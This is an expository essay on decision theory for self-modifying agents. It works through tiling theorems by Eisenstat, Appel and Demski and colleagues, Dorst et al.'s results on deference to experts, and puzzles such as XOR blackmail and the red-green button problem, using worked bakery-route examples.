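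The second case is the worrying one for a self-modifying agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a seller who has a deterministic program's source code can predict it perfectly. An unpredictable coin would help only if the buyer used it, and the seller could empty both boxes whenever she saw the buyer toss one. They also consider a buyer who, on Tuesday, follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This buyer keeps its $0.20, but still takes a box when there is no Monday decision. A buyer who considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it would decline both boxes here, and would still take both in Newcomb's problem.

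Another defence is that the buyer on Monday may reasonably disagree with herself on Tuesday. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to one box before the prediction but not afterwards, because only the earlier commitment can affect what the predictor puts in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such change occurs between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday.

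Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends such disagreements more generally, using a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the visible box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on the prediction. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25. Once the agent has settled on its boxes, it is confident in the predictor and bets that the prediction was accurate. But whatever the prediction was, the agent would have ended up with $50 more by making the opposite choice of boxes and the opposite bet. An agent that chose both acts at once by plugging them in would therefore never bet on accuracy.

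Schwarz answers that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like those of another person. Two people who each do their best can still end up with a result that they could have improved on by acting together. This is a fair defence of an agent that can't bind its future self, but a self-modifying agent can do so because it chooses the code that will make the later decision. If it would choose a different bet from the one its successor will choose, it has a reason to rewrite the successor, even if neither has made a mistake.

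### Actions the agent never takes

These arguments all concern actions the agent might take. Experience can't correct a belief about an action the agent never tries, and a bet on such an action is void. abramdemski calls this a major caveat, because two agents can forecast their own results accurately and still act differently forever.

*XOR blackmail* is an example ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both"). A homeowner worried about termites, which would do $1,000,000 worth of damage, receives a letter asking for $1,000. The letter is from an honest and reliable predictor that sends it in exactly two situations: the house has termites and the homeowner will refuse to pay, or the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay.

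A homeowner who conditions on the action pays, because paying means that there are no termites and refusing means that there are. A homeowner who plugs in the payment refuses, because the termites are either there already or not, so the payment would be wasted. Each is right about the action they take, since the first finds no termites and the second finds some. The post describes both as expecting no disaster, but under the letter's rule only the one who pays can expect that. They disagree about the action they don't take, which neither ever tests.

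Accurate forecasts also don't show which homeowner is better off. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. A homeowner who always pays gets the letter in the 99 cases without termites and pays $990 on average. One who always refuses gets it only in the remaining case and pays nothing, yet has termites just as often.

One could extend the conditional values to actions that an agent never takes by supposing that it takes each with some small probability, then taking the limit of the values as that probability goes to zero. But abramdemski knows of no convincing argument that the plugged-in values must match these limits. The post tentatively groups XOR blackmail with counterfactual mugging, because the result depends on how the homeowner would answer a letter even when none comes. Such problems would then call for an agent that chooses without updating on the letter. On the remaining problems,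 abramdemski expects rational causal agents to end up acting as evidential agents do.

abramdemski also doubts that strange beliefs about untaken actions will get in the way of proofs about self-modification, since the assumptions in those proofs concern actions that agents do take. But a rewrite of the agent's own code is often one of these untaken actions. If an agent wrongly believed that any rewrite would ruin it, it could meet the equality condition every day, trust its successor, and never discover the mistake.

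## Appel's argument for keeping one's own algorithm

In Eisenstat's theorem, rewriting the agent's code is no different from any other action. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, which Appel posted in 2018, instead makes the choice of the next program part of every decision. Its conclusion is that an agent that starts out maximising expected utility will choose another expected utility maximiser as its successor at every step, forever. The proof needs four assumptions:

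- The equality condition holds.
- The environment is fair, so that learning which action the agent takes does not change the expected utility of a given sequence of actions.
- The next agent can work out what any rival program would do next, and copy it. Appel calls this *strategy stealing*.
- The present agent trusts its later self's expectations, given what it is about to do.

The agent must also keep its own procedure when a rival ties with it. abramdemski called the result "very preliminary", and Appel hoped readers would give the proof "a good kicking".

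### A decision that includes the next program

Each program in Appel's model outputs an action and the program that will run next. Tonight the bakery's program might output "take the bridge, then run this same planner" or "take the bridge, then run the ring-road replacement". The program that runs tomorrow will also output a route and a successor, and so on.

At step *n*, the agent has a list of programs it could install. It considers every pair of an action *x* and a program π from the list, and outputs the pair with the highest value of

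E*ₙ*(U(past, *x*, π) | α*ₙ* = *x*).

Here α*ₙ* is the agent's own action at step *n*, π stands for everything that happens after the handover, including the actions of any programs that π installs later, and "Past" means whatever the maximisers at the earlier steps chose. U therefore takes an infinite list of actions, but the agent can describe that list with a few pieces of code, and this description is short enough for a logical inductor's traders to bet on.

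The agent conditions only on its action, not on its choice of successor program. If it is undecided between two routes and a hundred programs, it might give each route a probability of 1/2 but each pair of route and program only 1/200, and dividing by the smaller number would magnify errors. It also looks only one step ahead, so it never has to condition on a long sequence of actions.

Before choosing, the agent finds out what its predecessor did and runs the rival programs that its predecessor could have installed. It notes the action and successor that each program outputs, and adds those successors to its own list. It also works through the proof below for the coming step, so that its conditional expectations take the result into account.

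### A road authority with a copy of the code

The equality condition excludes agents that plug in their actions in matching pennies. It also excludes the faulty agent described earlier, which sometimes takes the worse of two actions.

To state fairness, let ⌜*r*⌝ be the name of the action that some program would take at step *n*, and let "rest" be that program's later actions. Then

E*ₙ*(U(past, ⌜*r*⌝, rest)) = E*ₙ*(U(past, ⌜*r*⌝, rest) | α*ₙ* = ⌜*r*⌝).

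A commenter on the post thought this assumption unnecessary because the utility function takes only actions as input, so it already seems unable to reward or punish how an agent reaches its decision. Appel replied that the environment can contain a copy of the agent, as when the opponent in matching pennies matches the output of the agent's original code.

Suppose that every night the road authority runs a copy of the bakery program's code and closes whichever route the copy chooses. An open route is worth 10 and a closed one 0. The score depends only on the van's route, because the closure is the same whichever program drives the van. But if the program assigns equal probability to choosing either route, the bridge has an expected value of 5 before the program learns its choice and 0 given that it chooses the bridge. A replacement that did the opposite of the old code would earn 10 every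 day, so the program has a good reason to install it. Appel takes cases like this to show that trust needs something like the fairness assumption. The commenter accepted the reply and restated the assumption to say that the utility of a sequence of actions must not be correlated with certain facts about what programs output.

Newcomb's problem also fails the test if the predictor works by running the maximiser's code. Suppose the agent is sure that its successor, if it were a maximiser, would take only the opaque box. Then the predictor has put $1,000,000 in that box. A different program that took both boxes would collect $1,001,000, so the agent would rather install that program, even though a maximiser that conditions on its actions would take one box.

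### Strategy stealing and the hamster dance

In the hamster dance example, suppose a correct movement earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the agent is 80 per cent sure that the next step is "left arm". Moving its left arm has an expected value of 0.8, while letting the dance policy move has a value of 1. An agent that can't find out the policy's next move should therefore hand over control, even though the environment is fair.

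If the agent can run the dance policy before it has to move, it sees the output "left arm", and its own left-arm movement is then also worth 1. It can copy the movement without handing over control. Formally, for every rival on the list at step *n* − 1, the next agent must have computed the rival's action by step *n*, and the rival's chosen successor must be on the next agent's list. The agent can then take the action the rival would have taken, and afterwards install the program the rival would have installed.

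This requirement is weaker than the one in Eisenstat's theorem, where the agent had to be able to name a rule's actions in advance. Tonight's program need not determine what a rival planner will do tomorrow, as long as tomorrow's program can do so in time. The agent can also follow a promising long plan without committing to it. Each day it copies the next action from a program that carries out the plan, and it can stop if it finds something better.

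But the next agent must be able to run all of its rivals. Suppose it has an hour each morning to choose a route, and fifty rival planners each need the full hour. It can't run them all and still choose in time. It also can't run even one planner in time if that planner needs a faster computer than the agent has. Appel acknowledges that one program in the model, the maximiser, is clearly more powerful than the rest. The theorem therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer its own procedure to that of a cleverer successor, and the agent would often do well to install that successor.

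The commenter made a related objection to the list of programs. Infinite sequences of actions are easy to search when the utility function is continuous, because the early actions nearly determine the utility and there are only finitely many ways to begin. The set of all programs can't be narrowed in this way, so a search through it would never finish. Appel answered that the agent searches only a smaller set of programs that are sure to finish in reasonable time, and that it can add more over time. But the commenter pointed out that every program in that set might be far from optimal. The theorem shows only that the agent prefers a maximiser to the alternatives on the list, so it guarantees little for an agent with a poor list.

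### Trusting an expectation before it exists

The remaining assumption is the one stated earlier about the later self's expectations:

E*ₙ₋₁*(E*ₙ*(U) | φ) = E*ₙ₋₁*(U | φ).

To make this plausible, Appel requires the later agent to give φ a probability of 1 exactly when φ is true.

The commenter objected that logical inductors don't meet this requirement. If φ is true but the axioms can neither prove nor refute it, an inductor's probability for φ stays below 1 even in the limit. Appel replied that the proof needs only statements of the form "my last action was *x*", which the later agent can check. The commenter added, and Appel agreed, that the later agent has to know the answer by step *n*, when it forms its expectations, and not just eventually.

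The commenter also asked whether a different condition would do:

E*ₙ₋₁*(E*ₙ*(U | φ)) = E*ₙ₋₁*(U | φ).

In this version the later agent conditions on φ, and the present agent averages the results over everything that might happen. Appel said that the proof would not work with this condition. The proof uses the later agent's expectation on the assumption that φ is true, while the suggested condition also averages over cases in which φ is false. In those cases the later agent already knows that φ is false, so calculating an expectation given φ would require dividing by zero.

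In the post, Appel found it "extremely plausible" that logical inductors satisfy the assumption in the limit when the later agent is sure to know whether φ is true. In the comments, Appel became less confident that it holds for every such condition and promised to work out where it goes wrong, but the thread contains no such explanation.

### The proof

Suppose that at step *n* − 1, tonight's program finds some action *x* and some rival program that together have a strictly higher expected utility than any pair with the maximiser as successor. In particular, the rival does better after *x* than the maximiser would. Let φ be "tonight's action is *x*", let "own" stand for the maximiser's choices from tomorrow onwards, and let "rival" stand for the rival's choices. Leaving out the earlier actions, which are the same on both sides,

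E*ₙ₋₁*(U(*x*, rival) | φ) > E*ₙ₋₁*(U(*x*, own) | φ).

The proof that this is impossible assumes φ and derives what tomorrow's maximiser would expect. Let ⌜*a*⌝ and ⌜*s*⌝ be the names of the action and successor that the maximiser will choose, ⌜*r*⌝ the name of the rival's action tomorrow, and let "last" mean "whatever I did last night".

1. *Apply the choice rule.* The maximiser picks the best pair available, and strategy stealing ensures that the rival's pair is available too. So E*ₙ*(U(last, ⌜*a*⌝, ⌜*s*⌝) | α*ₙ* = ⌜*a*⌝) ≥ E*ₙ*(U(last, ⌜*r*⌝, rest) | α*ₙ* = ⌜*r*⌝).
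2. *Stop naming the successor.* On the left, replace ⌜*s*⌝ with "whichever successor I choose".
3. *Stop naming the action.* By the equality condition, replace ⌜*a*⌝ with "whichever action I choose" and drop the condition. The left side is now E*ₙ*(U(last, own)).
4. *Use fairness.* On the right, drop the condition α*ₙ* = ⌜*r*⌝.
5. *Stop naming the rival's action.* The maximiser has run the rival and knows that its output is ⌜*r*⌝, so it can replace the name with "whatever the rival does". The right side is now E*ₙ*(U(last, rival)).
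6. *Name last night's action.* Tomorrow's maximiser knows that it was *x*, so *x* replaces "last" on both sides.

The result is that if φ is true, then

E*ₙ*(U(*x*, own)) ≥ E*ₙ*(U(*x*, rival)).

Tonight's program can go through this argument itself. Given φ, it therefore expects tomorrow's maximiser to value its own choices at least as highly as the rival's. Conditional trust lets tonight's program adopt that comparison:

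E*ₙ₋₁*(U(*x*, own) | φ) ≥ E*ₙ₋₁*(U(*x*, rival) | φ).

This contradicts the starting supposition, so no rival is strictly better, and the tie-breaking rule selects the maximiser. The same argument applies at every later step. It also justifies the agent's description of its past, because maximisers made all the earlier choices.

As in Eisenstat's proof, the agent's future choices appear only inside the later agent's expectations, so its current program doesn't have to predict them. This is why Appel singles out the equality condition as unusually important.

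Appel states the equality condition only for the action, but step 2 also needs it to hold for the successor. Appel argues that the same reasoning should apply to both. If one particular successor looks best and the agent is going to install it, then "I install whichever successor I choose" should be worth just as much as "I install this successor."

Appel is mainly dissatisfied that the proof needs exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. Small errors matter because ties should be common. A maximiser that can copy a rival's every move will often expect to do exactly as well as the rival would, and a tiny error could then tip the decision towards the rival. But the argument requires looking only one step ahead, so the errors don't build up over a long handover as they do in Eisenstat's proof.

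### Why random trial actions break the argument

An agent *explores* when it occasionally takes an action at random to see what happens. Step 1 fails for such an agent because the random action may not be the best one on its list.

Suppose tomorrow's program has a 99 per cent chance of taking an action worth 10 and a 1 per cent chance of taking an exploratory action worth 0. Tonight's program calculates an expected value of 9.9 for this successor and 10 for the same program without exploration, so it has a reason to remove the exploration. Appel compares this to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI is optimal relative to the distribution it starts with, and adding exploration would make it suboptimal by that standard.

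Without exploration, however, the conditional values of untaken actions become undefined or arbitrary, and the agent never gets the experience that could correct them.

An agent would lose less by exploring less and less often, but its trials can't become rare too quickly. According to Appel, a logical inductor's good properties extend to an action only if the probabilities of trying it on successive days add up to infinity. An agent that tries an action with probability 1/*n* on day *n* meets this requirement, although it can expect only about seven trials in the first 1,000 days and 14 in the first million. A probability of 1/*n*² falls too quickly, since the agent can then expect fewer than two trials in total. Even with 1/*n*, tonight's program would still gain slightly by cancelling tomorrow's trial, which is enough to break a proof that depends on exact comparisons.

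Appel was also unsure how the agent would behave in some standard problems. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that they will pay on reaching town. Once in town, an agent that takes into account that it has already been rescued sees only the cost of paying. Appel wanted a theorem that covered cases like this one, in which a later action affects the probability of an earlier observation. Another open case was a version of the procrastination paradox in which the agent should put off pressing a button as long as it can but must eventually press it.

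### Letting an expert choose

An agent that can't run a rival algorithm in time may still be wise to hand over control. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask in *Deference Done Better* when a person should let an expert decide for them. The expert could be someone better informed or the person's own future self.

In their model, the agent has a probability distribution over a finite number of possibilities. It also knows what the expert's probabilities would be in each possibility, but not which possibility is real. An option has a fixed utility in each possibility, whoever chooses it, so the model has a form of fairness built in. The agent *values* the expert if, for every finite set of options, following the expert's recommendation has at least as high an expected utility as any option the agent could pick itself:

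E(whatever the expert recommends) ≥ E(*o*), for every option *o*.

The left side of the inequality is the value of a generic claim, and the right side is the value of a specific one. Trusting a successor requires an inequality of this kind.

The agent *totally trusts* the expert if, for every quantity X and every number *t*,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least *t*) ≥ *t*.

An agent totally trusts an expert if, whenever it learns that the expert's estimate is above some threshold, its own estimate ends up above that threshold too. Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent values an expert if and only if it totally trusts the expert.

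In one of their examples, the agent thinks two possibilities are equally likely, which we can take to be that a bridge is open and that it is closed. If the bridge is open, the expert is 90 per cent confident that it is open, and if it is closed, the expert is 80 per cent confident that it is closed. A correct bet on the bridge wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The expert always bets correctly, so letting it choose is worth 1, while either bet is worth 0 by the agent's own probabilities. The agent should let the expert decide, but it should not adopt the expert's opinion, because if it learned that the expert was 90 per cent confident that the bridge was open, it could be certain that the bridge was open.

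Now suppose the expert always gives an 80 per cent chance to whichever possibility is false. It loses every bet, so letting it choose is worth −1. The causal agent in matching pennies is in much the same position, because whichever move it judges better loses.

A further theorem gives a two-part test for whether an expert deserves total trust. First, each opinion the expert might have must be an average of its other possible opinions and the opinion it would form on learning that it held this one. Second, the agent's own probabilities must be an average of the expert's possible opinions. The reliable expert passes because its 90 per cent for "open" lies between the 100 per cent it would give on learning that this was its opinion and the 20 per cent it would give if the bridge were closed. The unreliable expert fails because it gives "open" a 20 per cent chance when the bridge is open, and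 20 per cent is not between 100 per cent and its other possible opinion, 80 per cent.

Trusting an expert about every individual statement is not enough. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities, to which the agent assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. In this example, whenever the agent learns that the expert gives a statement at least some probability, it gives the statement at least that probability too, even if both are also taking some further fact as given. But there is an option that pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three possibilities. The agent values it at

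0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26,

so it would rather decline and get 0. The expert would accept the option in all three possibilities, with an expected value of at least 0.3. An agent that accepts a successor's probabilities statement by statement can therefore still have a reason to overrule its decisions.

Delegation differs from strategy stealing in its timing. In an example from *Local Trust*, you must decide, before you learn Alice's probabilities, whether to let her choose for you. She is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure of something, yet you do better by delegating, whatever the stakes. With strategy stealing, the next agent decides after seeing what the rival would do, so it can copy the rival on one day and ignore it the next. This is more flexible than delegation, but the agent needs time to run the rival.

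Total trust could also replace the equation that Appel came to doubt, at least when there are finitely many possibilities. Let X be U(*x*, own) − U(*x*, rival). The proof shows that if φ is true, the expected value of X for tomorrow's maximiser is at least 0. Dorst and colleagues show that total trust extends to estimates that take a further fact as given. So if tonight's program totally trusts tomorrow's maximiser, and the maximiser is sure to know φ when φ is true, then the program's expected value of X given φ must also be at least 0. The proof needs only this inequality, so the two agents' expectations don't have to match exactly.

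Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust can be stated in terms of accuracy. An agent totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when, on every measure of accuracy in a broad class, it expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own, and equally accurate only if it is certain that the two estimates are the same. The class consists of the measures by which anyone expects their own estimate to score better than any other fixed number. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) proves a corresponding result for all quantities at once. Expecting the expert to be more accurate on a single measure, such as squared error, is not enough for total trust. Tonight's program could expect tomorrow's estimates to have smaller squared errors than its own and still do better, in some decisions, by choosing for itself.

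## A theorem for agents that choose without updating

Eisenstat's theorem does not rule out self-modification in problems such as counterfactual mugging, where before the coin toss an agent would prefer to become one that hands over the $10 after heads. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* (UDT) has no such reason to rewrite itself, because it already gives the response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

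Such an agent should have no use for self-modification, but for years this was unproven. According to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, nobody knew whether the theory would recommend itself because there was no tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues set out to prove one in 2025.

### Choosing a response with the prior

A *policy* gives a response to every observation an agent might make. The agent's memories count as part of the observation, so "it is Monday evening and the bridge was closed yesterday" is a single observation. Let α(*o*) be the action that the agent's algorithm outputs when it observes *o*. The first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

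E(u | α(*o*) = ⌜*a*⌝).

The expectation uses the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it had before any observation. An evidential agent would also condition on the observation. In counterfactual mugging, paying after heads has the higher expected utility under the prior, so the UDT agent pays even after seeing heads.

The observation still matters because it determines which response the agent is choosing. In one of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best response to an empty history is 1/2, and the best response to the history "red" is 4/9. An agent that updated its beliefs after each draw would give the same answers, but a UDT agent can find them by comparing average scores over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn.

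The two methods can give different answers when the agent's reward depends on what it would do after some other observation. Demski and colleagues vary counterfactual mugging by giving the coin an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and letting the agent watch some demonstration tosses first. In one version, the predictor asks what the agent would do after heads *given those same demonstration tosses*. If *h* is the probability of heads that the tosses suggest, a policy of paying gains (1 − *h*) × $100 − *h* × $10 on average, so the agent should pay when *h* is below 10/11. Here the agent acts as if it had updated on the tosses, which the predictor also takes into account. In another version, the predictor pays out with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of paying across all the demonstration tosses it might have seen. The agent should then ignore the tosses, treat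 the coin as fair and pay.

### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which can fail when the payoff depends on the combination of responses. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

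Let *q* be the prior probability that the agent presses red on the other occasion, and suppose it regards the two presses as independent. Red is then worth 5*q* dollars and green is worth 10(1 − *q*). The agent presses red when

5*q* > 10(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is more than 2/3. At *q* = 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green is worth $2. An agent that reasons this way on both occasions ends up with $5 when it could have had $10.

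The result depends on what the agent believes about itself. If it were certain that its two presses would match, it would expect $10 from green and $5 from red, so it would press green. It would also press green if the experimenter never told it which press was which, because there would be only one observation and one response to choose.

The problem can also arise without memory loss. In a version from the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent sees how a coin has landed and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have picked differently had the coin landed the other way. The larger prize is again twice the smaller one, so the threshold is still 2/3. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* likens the agent's responses to players in a game who all want the same payoff. Choosing red on both occasions is stable in that game because neither player gains by switching alone.

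Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy π with the highest value of

E(u | α = ⌜π⌝),

where α without an observation stands for everything the agent's algorithm would do. With two buttons and two occasions there are four policies, and the agent picks the one that presses green twice. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions formally and notes that a UDT 1.1 agent that remembers its best policy need never calculate an expected utility again.

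The number of policies makes this impractical. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and then gets one of two observations. Over three steps it could face seven situations, so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies to compare. Over ten steps there are 1,023 situations and almost 10³⁰⁸ policies.

### Two theorems that assume too much

In the model of Demski and colleagues, a self-modifying action replaces the agent's responses to one or more observations with responses fixed in advance. Each such action has a twin that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the twin action is to pretend to do so.

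A policy's *effective policy* is the result of replacing every self-modifying action with its twin and writing the forced responses directly into the policy. It behaves like the original but never self-modifies. The model assumes that this procedure always ends in a single policy, which excludes edits that trigger further edits forever. The model also assumes that every edit is certain to work, unlike Soares's proof for agents that plug in their actions.

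The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes *policy fairness*, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A self-modifying policy therefore has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every response, so the agent never has to trust one decision when making another. The bakery's program would have to choose a route for every possible list of orders before its first delivery. A theorem about such an agent does not address the Vingean principle.

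The second theorem concerns UDT 1.0 and adds an assumption called *policy coordination*. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its responses, taken alone, is at least as good as the agent's actual response. An agent that presses red in the button problem violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is better overall than pressing red twice, but at *q* = 0.8 a single green press is worth $2 and a single red press is worth $4. This agent also has a reason to rewrite itself, because pressing green the first time and fixing its second press as green would be worth $10.

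To prove the theorem, suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action *m* at some observation. Policy fairness implies that its effective policy is worth as much as its actual one. Policy coordination implies that the effective policy's response to that observation is worth at least as much as *m*. But that response does not modify the agent, which contradicts the supposition.

The theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses one at a time, but the proof doesn't refer to how the agent decides. The agent trusts itself only because of what Demski and colleagues describe as "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

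### An example with two observations

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule, starting from assumptions about individual actions. Let *o* be what the bakery's program observes tonight and *o*′ what it will observe tomorrow morning. The program can load the van tonight or leave it until morning. If it loads the van tonight, it can also rewrite its response to *o*′, fixing either the bridge or the ring road as tomorrow's route.

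The bridge is the faster route, but it jams at seven, and a van loaded in the morning reaches it too late. The twin of each rewrite loads the van and runs through the steps of editing the code without changing it, which wastes computing time worth 0.2. The program's expected utility for each pair of responses, V(*a*, *b*) = E(u | α(*o*) = ⌜*a*⌝ and α(*o*′) = ⌜*b*⌝), is as follows.

| Tonight | Bridge tomorrow | Ring road tomorrow |
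|---|---|---|
| Load now | 10 | 6 |
| Load in the morning | 2 | 5 |
| Load now and pretend to rewrite | 9.8 | 5.8 |

These are all specific claims, because each names both actions. The proof also needs generic claims about tomorrow's route, and it uses two descriptions of that route:

- *solo* is the route *b* with the highest value of E(u | α(*o*′) = ⌜*b*⌝). It is the route that UDT 1.0 chooses tomorrow.
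- *joint* is the route that belongs to the best pair in the table, counting only actions tonight that modify nothing.

Here joint is the bridge, so "α(*o*′) = ⌜joint⌝" is the specific claim "tomorrow I take the bridge". Without the corner quotes, "α(*o*′) = joint" is a generic claim, and the program may not know which route joint is.

Both descriptions contain a calculation that tries named actions in turn. Demski and colleagues use a second pair of brackets, shaped like low corners, for the names the agent imagines filling in during that calculation. Ordinary corner quotes would be ambiguous there, since they could refer to a name that someone outside the agent had already filled in.

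### The five assumptions

1. *Limited self-modification.* A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one observation, which can't be the one the agent is responding to. The new response can't be a self-modifying action either.
2. *Fine-grained fairness.* Let *m* be a self-modifying action that forces the response *b*, and let *m̂* be its twin. Then E(u | α(*o*) = ⌜*m*⌝) = V(*m̂*, *b*).
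3. *Faith in joint argmax.* The highest value of E(u | α(*o*) = ⌜*a*⌝ and α(*o*′) = joint), over the possible actions *a* tonight, is at least as high as the highest value of V(*a*, *b*) over all pairs.
4. *Action coordination.* P(joint = solo) = 1.
5. *Knowledge of decision procedure.* P(α(*o*′) = solo) = 1.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. (The published proof refers to the third and fourth assumptions by other names, "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination".)

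Under fine-grained fairness, if the program would have taken a route tomorrow anyway, rewriting itself to take that route is worth the same as pretending to. The road authority that closes whichever route a copy of the original code chooses would violate this condition, because a rewrite could send the van over the bridge while the old code still chose the ring road.

The proof needs only half of this assumption, namely that the rewrite is worth no more than the corresponding pair. Suppose the program would choose the bridge freely only if its planning had found the bridge good. A forced choice would not be a sign of this, so the rewrite would be worth less than its value in the table. Fine-grained fairness would then fail, but the program would have even less reason to rewrite itself.

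Action coordination excludes the trap in the button problem. The best pair there is green and green, so joint is green, but solo is red whenever *q* is above 2/3. The bakery's program can fall into a similar trap. Let *w* be its prior probability of leaving the loading until morning. Suppose it will otherwise load now, and it treats its two choices as independent. The bridge taken alone is then worth 10 − 8*w* and the ring road 6 − *w*, so solo is the bridge only if *w* is below 4/7. At *w* = 0.8, the bridge is worth 3.6 and the ring road 5.2. Tomorrow's program would take the ring road, so tonight's program would do better to commit to the bridge in advance.

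The program must also be certain that joint and solo are the same route, but it need not know which route. Its knowledge of its decision procedure is similar. The program is certain that tomorrow's route will be whatever its rule selects, which is a generic claim.

### The proof, line by line

Suppose the program is considering the rewrite *m* that fixes the ring road. Each line of the proof gives a value at least as high as the line before.

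1. *Replace the rewrite with a pair.* By fine-grained fairness, E(u | α(*o*) = ⌜*m*⌝) = V(*m̂*, ring road) = 5.8.
2. *Choose the best action for tonight.* The twin modifies nothing, so it is one of the actions to compare. With the ring road still fixed for tomorrow, the best of them is to load now, which gives 6.
3. *Choose the best route for tomorrow.* The forced route is one of the routes to compare, so the best pair is worth at least as much. It is to load now and take the bridge, which gives 10.
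4. *Stop naming tomorrow's route.* By faith in joint argmax, some action tonight, together with "tomorrow I take the route from the best pair", has an expected utility of at least 10.
5. *Change the description.* By action coordination, the program is certain that joint and solo are the same route, so it can replace "the route from the best pair" with "the route my rule selects".
6. *Drop the description.* By knowledge of decision procedure, the program already believes that it will take the route its rule selects. Conditioning on something it is certain of changes nothing, so the value is now the highest E(u | α(*o*) = ⌜*a*⌝) over the actions tonight that modify nothing.

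The rewrite is worth 5.8 and an ordinary action tonight is worth at least 10, so the program has no reason to fix the ring road.

A rewrite that fixes the bridge as the route is a stronger option, because the bridge is the right route. Its values in the first three lines are 9.8, 10 and 10, and the remaining lines are the same as before. It loses only because editing the code lowers the value by 0.2. Without that reduction, it would tie with loading the van and leaving the code alone, and the theorem would allow the program to do either.

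The first three lines concern only named actions and show that a forced route is worth no more than the best route the program could name. This would be true for any agent that satisfied fine-grained fairness. But unless tonight's program rewrites itself to fix tomorrow's route, it is choosing only whether to leave that decision to its rule. It therefore needs a step from the best named route to the generic claim. Line 4 assumes this step by requiring the program to value a route it can't yet name at least as highly as the best one it can name, which is the theorem's most demanding requirement.

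Tonight's action is still named specifically throughout, as it should be, because the program is choosing it now. Only tomorrow's route becomes generic. Demski and colleagues therefore regard this result, unlike the first theorem, as respecting the Vingean principle.

The proof also does not need Appel's assumption that the agent trusts its later self's expectations, because tomorrow's program will rank the routes with the same prior that tonight's program is using. But if an agent with limited computing time keeps using a logical inductor's unreliable early probabilities as its prior, it may never benefit from its later thinking.

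### Why an inequality is enough

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* assumes that the generic and specific claims have equal expected utility, while faith in joint argmax requires only that the generic claim's expected utility be at least as high as the specific claim's. This is enough because the proof needs only an upper limit on the value of a rewrite. If the program expected 11 from letting its rule choose tomorrow's route and 10 from the best named route, it would have even less reason to fix a route than if the two were equal. Appel's proof also uses only this inequality at the step where it stops naming the maximiser's action.

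For an agent with coherent probabilities, however, the inequality becomes an equality again. The last two assumptions make the program certain that it will take the route described as joint. Given that it loads the van now, the value of the generic claim is therefore the average of 10 and 6, weighted by the probabilities that it takes the bridge and the ring road. This average equals 10 only if the program is certain that it will take the bridge after loading now.

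Suppose the program is only 90 per cent sure that its rule will pick the bridge. Loading now is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, so faith in joint argmax fails by 0.4. The rewrite that fixes the bridge as the route is still worth 9.8, so the program prefers it. The program satisfies all the other assumptions. It is certain that its rule will pick the better route, but it gives a 10 per cent probability to the rule picking the ring road, which it values at only 6.

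A small failure does only limited damage. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the theorem, lets the generic claim fall short of the best pair by an error ε and goes through the proof again. Line 4 is the only one that uses the assumption, and the lines after it are exact equalities, so the error passes through without growing:

E(u | α(*o*) = ⌜*m*⌝) ≤ the highest E(u | α(*o*) = ⌜*a*⌝) + ε.

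With ε = 0.4, a rewrite can be worth at most 0.4 more than the best ordinary action. In the example it is worth 0.2 more.

Meeting the assumption exactly can also leave some values undefined. If the program is certain that it won't load now and take the ring road afterwards, that pair of actions has probability zero, and conditioning on it gives no value. The 6 in the table must then come from somewhere else, perhaps from a limit as the pair's probability approaches zero. The value of the rewrite is likewise undefined if the program is certain that it won't choose the rewrite. The theorem takes all these values as given.

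### A simpler version with a stronger condition

An appendix to the paper by Demski and colleagues contains an earlier version of the proof. It keeps limited self-modification, fine-grained fairness and knowledge of decision procedure, but replaces the other two assumptions. Let φ be a specific claim about the agent's response to one other observation, such as "tonight I load now and pretend to rewrite". *Faith in argmax* requires that

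E(u | φ and I take whichever route is best given φ) ≥ the highest E(u | φ and α(*o*′) = ⌜*b*⌝).

This version is easier to read than the joint one because it holds tonight's action fixed and optimises only tomorrow's. It is a special case of the joint version. The paper states faith in joint argmax for any set of actions allowed at the first observation, and here that set contains a single action.

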